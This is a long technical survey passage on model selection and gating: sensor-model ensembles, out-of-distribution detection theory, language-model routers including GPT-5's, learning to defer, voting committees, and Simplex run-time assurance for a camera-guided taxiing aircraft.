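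Most of MetaSE's gain came from windows on which the models in the pool were split. In the two Transformer pools that Lee and colleagues examined, windows on which five to seven of the ten models were right accounted for 79% of the gain over the fixed group on HHAR and 59% on MotionSense. When eight or more were right, nearly any three models would work. On HHAR, MetaSE did worse than the fixed group on windows where at most two models were right.

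To see which mistakes mattered, Lee and colleagues replayed the recordings with an oracle correcting one kind of rejecter error at a time. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.84 points when the oracle caught every wrong answer the rejecters had missed, but by only 0.10 when it restored every right answer they had rejected. This suggests that the rejecters should reject more often, although the extra false rejections might lower accuracy more than the present ones do.

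The study includes no standard ablation, in which researchers remove one component at a time. A natural one would replace the routing table with a random choice among the sleeping models. Without it, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from good replacements and how much from leaving bad answers out of the vote.

The savings in computation are clearer. On a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer, MetaSE took 25.5 milliseconds per window and 625 kilobytes of memory. Running three models without a gate took 20.9 milliseconds and 613 kilobytes, and running all ten took 68.5 milliseconds and 2,046 kilobytes. The rejecters and the table lookup account for less than 0.1 milliseconds of the 4.6 that MetaSE adds, so most of the overhead probably comes from preparing the rejecters' inputs. Lee and colleagues did not measure the complete system's battery drain, but they found that it rises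 with the number of models run.

### Specialists that see different things

MetaSE's gain in accuracy may be small partly because its ten models are similar. Granmo (2023), in *TMComposites*, combined models that do specialise. They were Tsetlin machines, which learn simple logical rules that each vote for or against a class. One machine received images reduced to black-and-white shapes, two received coarse colour levels and one received the directions of edges. The shape machine was confident and accurate on large structures but did badly on colour textures, which the colour machines handled well.

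Granmo's gate divides each machine's vote totals by their range, so that no machine dominates just because its numbers are larger, and then adds the scaled totals. It has no rejecter or routing table. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, the four machines together reached 75.1% accuracy, while the best single machine reached 63.5%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 52.2% and 43.4%.

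These gains are far larger than MetaSE's, but they may not all come from using confidence. Granmo reports no plain majority vote, so we can't tell how much of the gain came simply from having four different machines. The range for each machine is also calculated from the whole set of inputs, while a live system would have to estimate it from earlier inputs.

### Metacognitive sensitivity

Psychologists call people's ability to judge their own knowledge *metacognition*. *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection* (Trinh, Pham and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological measure of it, meta-d′, in a gate that chooses between two image classifiers.

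The measure starts from d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which describes how well someone can separate two kinds of signal. If each kind produces a bell curve of internal evidence, d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. An unbiased observer is right 69% of the time if d′ is 1 and 84% of the time if it is 2. *Meta-d′* is the d′ at which an ideal observer's confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the measured confidence does. If a classifier's answers correspond to a d′ of 2 but its confidence separates right from wrong only as well as an ideal observer's would at a d′ of 1, its meta-d′ is 1.

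A less accurate model can be the better choice if its confidence is more informative. Suppose model X is right 70% of the time and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, while model Y is right 60% of the time and its confidence is high when it is right and low when it is wrong. When confidence is low, a gate switches to a fallback that is right half the time. With X, the system is right at most 70% of the time. With Y, it is right 60% of the time plus half of the remaining 40%, or 80%.

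Trinh and colleagues' gate is a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the result of each pick. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine.) For each image it receives four numbers, the current confidence and the recent meta-d′ of both models. It then estimates each model's chance of being right as a weighted sum of the four. In one of the two versions tested, it selects the model with the highest value of

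estimated chance of being right + α × uncertainty of that estimate,

where the constant α sets how much the gate favours a model it has tried less often in similar circumstances. The other version draws a random value for the weights from their likely range, which also makes it try both models. The gate first calculates meta-d′ from 100 images and then updates it every 50 images, always using the latest 100.

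The table shows how many percentage points the gate gained over the better model of each pair on CIFAR-10.

| Pair of networks | After 300 images | After 700 images | After 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and ViT | +7.1 | +1.4 | +3.5 |
| AlexNet and GoogLeNet | +7.9 | −0.2 | +1.6 |
| EfficientNet and ViT | +8.2 | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| EfficientNet and GoogLeNet | +4.2 | +2.2 | +2.5 |

An accuracy measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could explain the smaller gains. In a second test, on a mix of photographs, drawings and paintings, the gate was 1.0 point more accurate than the better of two vision-language models after 4,000 images. With a stronger pair that was already right more than 98% of the time, the gain was 0.1 point.

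These results don't show that meta-d′ helped, because Trinh and colleagues didn't test a bandit that received only the two confidences, or a plain average of the two models' probabilities. They also describe meta-d′ as independent of a model's accuracy, which is doubtful. Meta-d′ corrects for general overconfidence, but it tends to rise with accuracy, which is why psychologists often divide it by d′. The bandit may therefore have used meta-d′ partly as a record of recent accuracy.

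The larger obstacle for a phone is that this gate needs the true label after every image, to train the bandit and to update meta-d′. It suits a setting where someone checks the answers soon afterwards. MetaSE needs labels only before the phone goes into use.

### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

All these gates assume that the relation between a model's output and its accuracy stays the same. This assumption is least safe on inputs unlike the training data. For example, a classifier with six activity labels must divide its probability among those six, even if the device's owner is doing something else, such as riding a scooter.

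Detecting such inputs is called *out-of-distribution detection*. A scooter ride is a *semantic shift*, since the right answer is not on the list. Moving the phone from a pocket to a bag is a *covariate shift*, since the readings change but the activities stay the same.

Could a detector learn to recognise every unfamiliar input from familiar examples alone? Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that in general it could not. In their set-up, a learner sees only familiar examples. It must then classify new familiar inputs and flag unfamiliar ones, which make up an unknown share α of the test. If R_in is a rule's error on familiar inputs and R_out its error on unfamiliar ones, the total error is

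(1 − α) × R_in + α × R_out.

Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm, given enough examples, can get as close as desired to the best available rule for every allowed combination of familiar and unfamiliar data.

The first impossibility result applies when every combination is allowed, including those where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. If a sensor reading is equally common in both groups, the best rule accepts it when α is 10% and flags it when α is 90%. The training data are identical in the two cases, so no algorithm can be right in both.

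Fang and colleagues then ruled out any overlap and found that detection could still be unlearnable. This second result makes three assumptions about the rules from which the learner chooses:

- The rules have a finite *VC dimension*, which limits how complicated their boundaries can be.
- For every possible input, at least one rule flags it.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a rule may accept as familiar.

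Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an input in a gap could belong to either group. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, for instance when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) sharpened both sides of this result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They proved that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that detection is learnable, even if the learner may use any rule and the number of examples it needs has no fixed limit. But detection becomes learnable if unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some known distance τ from the familiar ones. Their general procedure then in effect accepts an input only if it lies within τ of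 a training example. A phone in a tumble dryer would probably meet the distance condition, but a phone in a different pocket probably would not.

These theorems don't prove that a rejecter must fail. They apply to detectors that must work for every allowed combination, but a real phone encounters only some of them. A rejecter also has a different task, because it should accept an unfamiliar window if the model classifies it correctly.

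Most experiments that measure the problem use images and report the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one. Random guessing scores 50%. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), most detectors scored between 54% and 59% on small covariate shifts and around 74% to 76% on larger ones.

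Covariate shift also makes new classes harder to detect. In one test in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), detectors had to separate ordinary photographs of new objects from familiar objects that all appeared in an altered form, such as a sketch. Most existing detectors scored between 50% and 69%, and the paper's own method reached about 80%.

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on MetaSE. It applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise and blur, to both familiar and unfamiliar images. Detectors that rely on statistics from the training data fell to an AUROC of about 50%. This group includes one of the signals that MetaSE's rejecters receive, as well as methods that use Mahalanobis distance. The paper's own method keeps updating its estimates of what familiar and unfamiliar images look like as data comes in, and under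 corruption it scored at least 9 points higher than earlier methods on the ImageNet tests. However, the main tests contained equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, which is rarely true in use. The method also relies on the classifier's confidence to sort the first batch and to check itself later.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that simple confidence scores based on a model's output probabilities were the best at catching misclassified familiar images. For unfamiliar images, the best score depended on the type of network and on how different the images were. A gate designer who doesn't know how different the images will be therefore can't choose one score that is best in every case.

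Confidence also becomes less useful for catching errors. Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on increasingly corrupted pictures, and a cancer detector on tissue images from a different hospital. As the corruption got stronger, the system fell further below its oracle, so rejecting the least confident answers removed fewer errors than it should have.

MetaSE's tests cover one mild shift, from the people in the training data to new people. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the rejecters' signals may become less informative under larger changes. Agreement among the models offers only limited protection. Ten models with the same architecture and training data can all make the same mistake, much as the French electricity models did when the lockdown began, and if the three awake models do so, their agreement wrongly counts as evidence that each is right.

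Even when the rejecters detect a problem, MetaSE cannot abstain. If all three correctly rejected their models' answers during a scooter ride, MetaSE would still report the three models' combined answer. That hardly matters for an exercise diary, but a phone that calls an ambulance when its owner falls would need a proper fallback, as would an aircraft that steers by camera.

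## Routers that choose a language model for each question

MetaSE could use a model's answer to decide whether to trust it. A router for language models usually has to choose from the user's question alone, because running every candidate first would cost more than always using the best one. The best-known trial of this design began in August 2025, when OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT as part of GPT-5. OpenAI withdrew most of the router over the next thirteen months.

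### The GPT-5 router

GPT-5 was a system of several models. In its launch statement, OpenAI described a fast model for most questions, a slower *reasoning model* for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers. The router's choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether the question needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". When users reached their usage limits, a smaller version of each model took over.

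OpenAI kept training GPT-5's router after launch, using measured correctness, how often people preferred its responses, and when users switched models by hand. OpenAI did not disclose the router's architecture, as *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* notes, so outsiders can't tell how much each signal counted.

Signals from users are weak evidence that the router chose the wrong model. A user who doesn't notice a mistake has no reason to switch models, and one who switches to the fast model may just be in a hurry. Météo-France can score all eleven of its forecasts once it knows the temperature, but ChatGPT normally has no answer from the other model to compare.

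Fortune (2025) reported that after GPT-5 launched, developers complained of degraded performance and many people blamed the router. Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the automatic switcher had at times made GPT-5 perform significantly worse. Presumably the switcher sent hard questions to the fast model. OpenAI promised better routing decisions and a clearer sign of which model was active. The Decoder reported that OpenAI soon let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" and brought back the older GPT-4o.

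In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a second gate, for safety. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who explained that the system might switch models mid-chat when sensitive or emotional topics came up. It routed each message separately, and each switch was temporary.

Three months later, OpenAI removed the original router for free users and subscribers to the low-cost Go plan and made GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, their default. The company said it wanted to give users more control, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025). The Decoder pointed to waiting times, since a reasoning model can take minutes to answer. The router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%, but it had reportedly hurt daily user numbers.

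At launch, OpenAI wrote that it planned to merge the fast and reasoning models "in the near future". A year later, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the merger for the paid Plus and Pro plans. One model now gave both quick and deep answers, and users set the amount of thought with a slider. OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for those plans on 14 September 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety.

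As of late October 2026, Plus and Pro users get GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats and pick a level of reasoning from Instant to Extra High. A separate Pro option uses the larger GPT-6 Astra. Free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna and can press a Think button for harder questions. In effect, users now do the gate's job by choosing how much reasoning to use. They know whether they are in a hurry and how much the answer matters, which a router has to estimate, but they may not know that a question is hard.

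### How a router learns to choose

To build most research routers, developers run every candidate model on the same few thousand questions, mark the answers, and use the marks to train a predictor that estimates each model's chance of success on a new question. The predictor's input is usually an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises the meaning of a text.

A simple predictor uses *nearest neighbours*, much as KNORA-U did with sensor readings. If the large model answered eight of the ten most similar marked questions correctly and the small model three, their estimated chances of answering the new question correctly are 0.8 and 0.3.

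The router then subtracts a price for cost. For question x it picks the model i with the highest value of

qᵢ(x) − λcᵢ,

where qᵢ(x) is the predicted quality of the answer, cᵢ is the cost of running the model, and λ states how much quality each extra cent has to buy.

In the invented example below, λ is 0.02, so an extra cent is worth spending only if it raises the chance of a right answer by at least two percentage points. Each cell gives the predicted chance, followed by the score after subtracting the price.

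| Question | Small (0.1 cents) | Medium (1 cent) | Large (6 cents) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a capital city | 0.97 → 0.968 | 0.98 → 0.960 | 0.99 → 0.870 | Small |
| Summarise a contract | 0.70 → 0.698 | 0.86 → 0.840 | 0.91 → 0.790 | Medium |
| Prove a theorem | 0.10 → 0.098 | 0.35 → 0.330 | 0.75 → 0.630 | Large |

If the predictions are right, the router answers 86% of such questions correctly at an average cost of 2.4 cents. The large model alone would answer 88% correctly at 6 cents, so the router costs 60% less and is about two points less accurate. When λ = 0, the router sends every question to the large model. When λ = 0.15, it sends the theorem to the medium model, because 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20 is greater than 0.75 − 0.90 = −0.15. An operator can vary λ to plot accuracy against cost and choose a point on the curve.

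As with the phone's classifiers, the comparison works only if the predictions are calibrated across models.

### Learning to defer

A gate can also hand a case to a human. Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each handoff and assumes that the human is always right. *Learning to defer* drops that assumption. The system learns both to predict and to decide when to delegate, whereas older systems apply a threshold to the model's confidence (Montreuil, 2026, *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*).

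If deferring costs c, the system should defer when

chance that the human is right − c > chance that the model is right,

with both chances estimated for the case at hand. Suppose a model reads medical scans and a doctor's time costs 0.1 on this scale. On one scan the model is right with probability 0.80 and the doctor with probability 0.95. Deferring is worth 0.85, so the doctor should take it. On another, blurred scan the model's chance is 0.60 and the doctor's only 0.62. Deferring is worth 0.52, so the model should keep it. A confidence threshold of 0.7 would get both cases backwards.

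Training the two parts together also lets the model use its limited capacity on the scans it will handle, since it doesn't have to be good at the kinds the doctor will always take.

With several experts, the system picks the one with the highest accuracy minus cost. This is the same formula the router uses, but the pool includes both people and models. Montreuil has also developed versions that consult the best k experts together, since a cancer case may need a radiologist, a pathologist and an oncologist. Another version, still in progress, handles experts who are not always available, such as doctors who work only certain hours. This is the problem of sleeping specialists, except that the gate has no control over the experts' schedules.

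Montreuil notes that current methods get worse when the data shift. People can also craft inputs that mislead a router.

### Measuring a router against an oracle

Researchers often judge a router by where it falls between the best single model and an oracle that picks a correct model for every question whenever there is one. The share of the gap closed is

(router − best single model) / (oracle − best single model).

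Suppose the best of several models answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and at least one model answers correctly on each of 90 questions. A router that gets 75 right closes (75 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 25% of the gap between the best single model and a perfect router. A router that gets 66 right scores −20% on this measure, and its operator would do better to send every question to the best single model.

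Some benchmarks instead divide the router's accuracy by the oracle's. This makes the same router look much better, at 75/90, or 83%, but the best single model scores 78% by that measure without any routing.

### What the benchmarks found

RouterBench, which Hu, Bieker and colleagues released in 2024, lets researchers compare routers without paying to run any model. It stores about 405,000 results from models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Mistral 7B, which can be used to test a new router.

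*LLMRank* (2025) shows which of RouterBench's eleven models an oracle would use. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it picks GPT-4 for only 1.4% of questions and the much smaller Mistral 7B for 29%. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, it picks GPT-4 for less than 1%. The oracle evidently picks a cheap model whenever one is right. This suggests large savings, although some of the cheap models' right answers on a multiple-choice test will be guesses.

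*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve routers, including GPT-5's and two other commercial ones, on 8,400 questions from 44 subject categories. All of them fell short of the oracle, mostly because they used expensive models when cheaper ones were good enough. Most had about the same cost and accuracy as their strongest model used alone. Two cut costs by roughly 35% with a loss of accuracy under 2%. Another, NIRT-BERT, matched its best model's accuracy but cost 3.78 times as much.

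GPT-5 had the highest accuracy at every level of difficulty and still came fifth on RouterArena's main score, which combines accuracy A with a cost score C:

S = 1.1 × A × C / (0.1 × A + C).

C runs from 0 at $200 per thousand questions to 1 at less than half a cent, and falls by the same amount each time the cost doubles. A router with 75% accuracy at $10 scores 0.65, while one with 70% accuracy at $1 scores 0.67. Whether the second is better depends on how serious a mistake is for the user, which the formula doesn't take into account.

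GPT-5 is seventh in the overall table. Lu and colleagues say they ordered the table by each router's average rank over six measures, but the order doesn't match the printed averages. GPT-5 would tie for third by those averages, though it was ranked on only one of the six measures. Each router also used its own pool of models, and several pools dated from 2023 or 2024. A mediocre gate with strong models can beat a good gate with weak ones, so the table is weak evidence of how good the gates themselves are.

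Several routers often changed their choice of model when Lu and colleagues reworded a question or added typing errors. This suggests that these routers respond partly to wording unrelated to the question's difficulty, though the change does no harm if both models would have answered correctly.

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison fairer by giving every router the same pool of models. One of its tests used 20 small models of similar size on 15 sets of questions. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average accuracies, and the last column is calculated from them.

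| Method | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8% | −81% |
| RouterDC | 61.3% | −28% |
| Best single model, chosen in hindsight | 68.0% | 0% |
| GraphRouter | 70.3% | 10% |
| EmbedLLM | 71.2% | 14% |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.9% | 16% |
| Avengers | 71.9% | 17% |
| Best model for each set of questions, chosen in hindsight | 73.1% | 22% |
| Oracle for each question | 91.6% | 100% |

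Four of the five learned routers beat the simple baseline by two to four points, and the fifth did much worse. The most successful, Avengers, is also among the simplest. It sorts questions into clusters and needs no neural-network training of its own. None of the routers matched a rule that assigns each set of questions to the model that performs best on it. Li and colleagues suspect that routers mostly learn to tell broad subjects apart, such as mathematics from code.

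Even these gains may be larger than users would see, because users' questions don't come from the 15 exams in the collection. The test used about 30% of the collection's questions, and the routers apparently trained on the rest, so the training and test questions were similar. In a second test, with 13 large models of very different prices, several recent routers and the commercial service OpenRouter failed to beat the best single model.

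The routers do worst on questions that few models can answer. On 410 test questions, about 12% of the total, at most three of the 20 small models were right. Avengers picked a correct model for 24.6% of these questions and EmbedLLM for 23.2%.

*The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 methods on five benchmarks and found the same ceiling. Nearest-neighbour routers did about as well as elaborate ones. More training data, larger text encoders and further training raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. The study attributes the ceiling to the input, because a question's meaning shows its subject but often not which model will get it wrong. A router may therefore need to see part of an attempt or a model's confidence in a first answer. A phone running MetaSE already works this way, and so do *cascades*, which start with a small model and move to a larger one if the first answer looks doubtful.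 This requires an extra run for every question that moves up.

### Lucky answers

The oracle's score may also overstate what a router could achieve. A language model's answers vary from run to run, because the program usually picks each word partly at random. Suppose ten models each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of one another. At least one of them is right on 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%, of questions, so the oracle scores almost 50 points higher than any single model. But no router could average more than 50%, because nothing distinguishes the models. Statisticians call this effect the *optimizer's curse*, and it also made the best of 100 worthless trading rules look good. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) corrects for it.

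Running the models a second time shows how much of the oracle's score is luck. The researcher picks the best model for each question on one run and scores that choice on another. In the example, the oracle's score drops from 99.9% to 50%. When *VidRouteBench* (2026) did this for systems that generate video, 47% of the gap remained. A router could use what remained, gaining 0.188 points of quality when trained on real labels and 0.010 when trained on shuffled ones. The same analysis of twelve commercial models on RewardBench found almost no specialisation that a router could predict.

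Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, studied five copies of a text-and-image model that differed only in the random seed used in training. Chance alone reproduced 0.096 of the 0.113 oracle gap (85%), and neither routing nor voting produced a detectable improvement. In a control where the models had predictable specialities, a router recovered about half the gap.

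The evidence for language models is mixed. *The Routing Plateau* reports that the gap largely survives repeated sampling, which suggests that different models have different strengths. Models from separate developers should differ more than five copies of one model. But a router may still be unable to use a repeatable strength, because one model may solve a certain puzzle every time for reasons that the puzzle's wording doesn't reveal.

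This uncertainty affects how good the routers look. If half of the gap in the table above were luck, Avengers would have closed a third of the achievable gap instead of a sixth. Its accuracy would still be 71.9%, and its gain over the best single model would be unchanged, so an operator should look at that gain first.

### When the models change

A router's table of scores describes particular models, which developers replace quickly. The default for ChatGPT's free users was GPT-5.2 Instant in December 2025, GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026 and GPT-6 Luna in October.

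In the three-model example, suppose a new small model at the same price raises the chance of a good contract summary from 0.70 to 0.85. Its score is now 0.848, just above the medium model's 0.840. A router that still uses the old estimate keeps sending contracts to the medium model, at ten times the price. It is worse when an update weakens a model at some task and the router keeps sending it that task. The influenza forecasters faced the same problem when teams rebuilt their models between winters.

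Updating a simple router for a new model is fairly cheap. The operator runs the model on the stored questions, marks the answers and adds a column to the table. Li and colleagues spent $2,772 testing 13 large models on about 12,400 questions, or roughly $213 a model. *The Capability Frontier* also describes routers that estimate a question's difficulty separately from each model's abilities, so that a new model needs only a new ability profile. However, old questions become less useful over time, because the router can't use a question to choose between models once they all answer it correctly.

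### One model or a committee

Instead of picking one model, a system can ask several and let them vote. If three models are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

If one model is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, a majority vote among them is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the better one when it is right.

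*Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, NeurIPS 2025) gives two methods for finding a good committee of models while answering questions. The first starts with every model and tracks a range of plausible accuracies for each. When one model's range falls entirely below another's, the method checks whether the committee would do better without the weaker models and, if so, drops them permanently. The second keeps every model and gives more votes to the accurate ones.

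Both methods come with a bound on regret against the best possible committee, which is a harder standard than the best single model. The gradient trick gave a similar bound for forecasts of electricity demand, which can be averaged, unlike quiz answers. Both methods need marks for every model's answer, and neither takes the question into account, so the committee is the same for algebra and law.

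Liu and Etesami tested pools of up to nine small models. The table compares their committees' accuracy with that of Microsoft's phi-4, the best model in the pool. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and BoolQ consists of true-or-false questions.

| Test | phi-4 alone | Committee from nine models | Committee from a smaller pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.7% | 92.7% | 91.8% (six models) |
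| CommonsenseQA | 78.9% | 80.5% | 81.0% (five models) |
| BoolQ | 71.6% | 67.5% | 73.5% (five models) |

The committees clearly beat the study's two other learning algorithms but had little or no advantage over the best single model. On GSM8K they matched it. Their small lead on CommonsenseQA probably comes from differences between the two measurements, since a committee with a single member reached 80.7% in the same experiment. On BoolQ the larger pool did worse than phi-4 alone.

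The pool was poorly suited to voting because its members' accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 8% to 93%, and a model that is nearly always wrong adds little to a vote. Voting would be more likely to work with models of similar accuracy that fail on different questions.

Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. For open-ended questions, Liu and Etesami have each model propose an answer, and then the models vote on the proposals. Voting also means paying to run every model. In the three-model example, asking all three costs 7.1 cents a question, compared with 6 cents for the large model alone and 2.4 cents for the router.

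## A camera-guided aircraft with a monitor and a fallback

Designers of an aircraft steered by a model want a guarantee that it will stay on the runway even when the model is wrong. A user can ask again after getting a poor answer from the wrong language model, but an aircraft can't retry after running off the runway. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, worked with three research partners on a demonstration of a system meant to provide this guarantee for an aircraft that taxis by camera, with support from the US defence research agency DARPA. The system's gate checks whether the aircraft could still stop on the runway if the model were wrong, so it doesn't need to determine whether the model is right.

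### Why nobody can verify the network

The demonstration used a Boeing taxiing platform. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes TaxiNet, a Boeing system of the same kind. A neural network estimates two numbers from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing. The *cross-track error* is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, and the *heading error* is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline.

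Such networks can be large. One in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters, and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels.

Under the usual rules for aviation software, developers have to show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, explains why this fails for a neural network. Nothing in the network's code corresponds to a particular requirement, so testers can't show that it does nothing else. With *run-time assurance*, developers accept that the network may have unintended behaviour. Monitors check the system while it operates, and a safer behaviour takes over before the unintended behaviour can do harm.

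### The Simplex architecture

This design goes back to the computer scientist Lui Sha, who published *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* in 2001. His *Simplex architecture* combines two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). The University of Illinois lecture *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on Sha's slides, shows three parts: a complex subsystem that performs well, a simple and highly reliable fallback, and a safety check that switches between them.

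Sorting a list is an easy case. Suppose a fast sorting program may have bugs. A short program checks that the fast program's output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the check fails, a slow but proven program sorts the original list. The final list is therefore always correct, and a bug in the fast program can only delay it.

An aircraft is a harder case because the check has to come before the damage. Engineers therefore need to know the *recoverable region*, the set of states (combinations of position, heading and speed) from which the fallback, if it took over, would keep the aircraft within its safety limits. An aircraft whose wheels are 10 cm from the runway's edge and drifting outwards at 1 m/s is still on the runway, but it is outside the recoverable region because no brakes could stop it in time.

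Write s for the current state, δ for the time until the next check could take effect, and R for the recoverable region. The network keeps control only if

Reach(s, δ) ⊆ R,

where Reach(s, δ) contains every state the aircraft could reach within δ under any steering command. The safety proof is then short. Suppose the aircraft starts in R. At each check, either the network can't take it out of R before the next one, or the fallback takes over while the aircraft is still in R. In both cases it stays on the runway. The argument never uses the network's accuracy.

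### How far from the edge the monitor must act

Suppose the aircraft taxis at 10 m/s and drifts sideways at 1 m/s because the network is steering slightly off course. The fallback brakes at 2.5 m/s² and holds the heading, so stopping takes 10/2.5 = 4 s. The drift falls in proportion to the speed, so it averages 0.5 m/s and carries the aircraft 2 m sideways. If detection takes 0.5 s, the aircraft drifts another 0.5 m before braking starts. The monitor must therefore act at least 2.5 m from the edge, plus its own position error. In general,

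margin = u × (τ + v / 2a) + ε,

where u is the sideways speed, τ the detection delay, v the forward speed, a the braking rate and ε the largest error in the monitor's position estimate. The table shows the margin without ε.

| Situation | Drift before braking | Drift while braking | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, as above | 0.5 m | 2.0 m | 2.5 m |
| 10 m/s, detection takes 1 s | 1.0 m | 2.0 m | 3.0 m |
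| 10 m/s, drift rises to 1.5 m/s during the delay | 0.6 m | 3.0 m | 3.6 m |
| 10 m/s, slippery runway that halves the braking | 0.5 m | 4.0 m | 4.5 m |
| 5 m/s, same heading | 0.25 m | 0.5 m | 0.75 m |

A faulty network is still steering during the delay and may turn the aircraft further off course. A proper calculation has to assume the sharpest turn the network could command, so 2.5 m is too small a margin unless something else limits the steering. Halving the speed halves both the drift and the stopping time, so the margin falls by 70%.

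### The monitors and their commands

The aircraft needs an estimate of its position that doesn't come from the network. Cofer's design has three monitors for this and a fourth that checks the images.

| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up GPS velocity measurements | Preferred |
| Computer vision | Detects the centreline from edges and patterns | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and to reset the GPS position |
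| Inertial | Adds up acceleration measurements | When neither of the others is available |
| Confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the training data | To let the aircraft recover from a temporary slowdown or halt |

A program called the monitor selector uses whichever position estimate currently has the highest confidence. It needs to keep choosing because some errors grow over time. For illustration, a constant velocity error of 0.05 m/s makes a GPS-based estimate wrong by 1.5 m after 30 seconds. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² makes an inertial estimate wrong by 4.5 m over the same period, because it causes a growing velocity error, which in turn adds to the position error. Each metre of position error adds a metre to the margin.

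A second program, the contingency manager, gives one of three commands: NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. It chooses based on where the aircraft is now and where it would stop if it braked. SLOW shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary halts.

The confidence monitor does a kind of out-of-distribution detection, which is often unreliable. Relying on it is fairly safe in Cofer's design, because the position monitors can still stop the aircraft if the confidence monitor wrongly lets it resume.

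### What the tests showed

Cofer's team used badly trained networks to imitate unexpected behaviour. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon. Another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both tests the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report the number of runs, the error rate or the number of unnecessary stops, so the tests show that the design can catch this kind of fault but not how often it would.

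*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports error figures for similar networks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored this GE study but has not adopted it as policy. The study used images from a flight simulator, shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels. Four small networks each learned from images in one lighting condition, and a fifth learned from images in all four. The table gives their mean squared error on new images, with the position and heading errors combined.

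| Training images | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The morning network's error doubles in the afternoon and is about 45 times as high at night. Each daytime specialist has a lower error than the generalist in the light it was trained for, but the night specialist has a higher error than the generalist at night. A gate that always chose the specialist for the current light would have an average error of 7.1 over the four conditions, worse than the generalist's 6.4. Using the generalist at night instead would lower the gate's average to 5.6. The generalist had four times as many training images as each specialist, so this comparison favours it somewhat.

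Even the generalist's error at night is about five times its daytime average, so choosing a better network would not remove the need for a monitor.

### What the proof covers

A Simplex proof guarantees that the aircraft won't leave the runway as long as three assumptions hold, whereas the regret bounds for electricity forecasts only compare a system with its own models.

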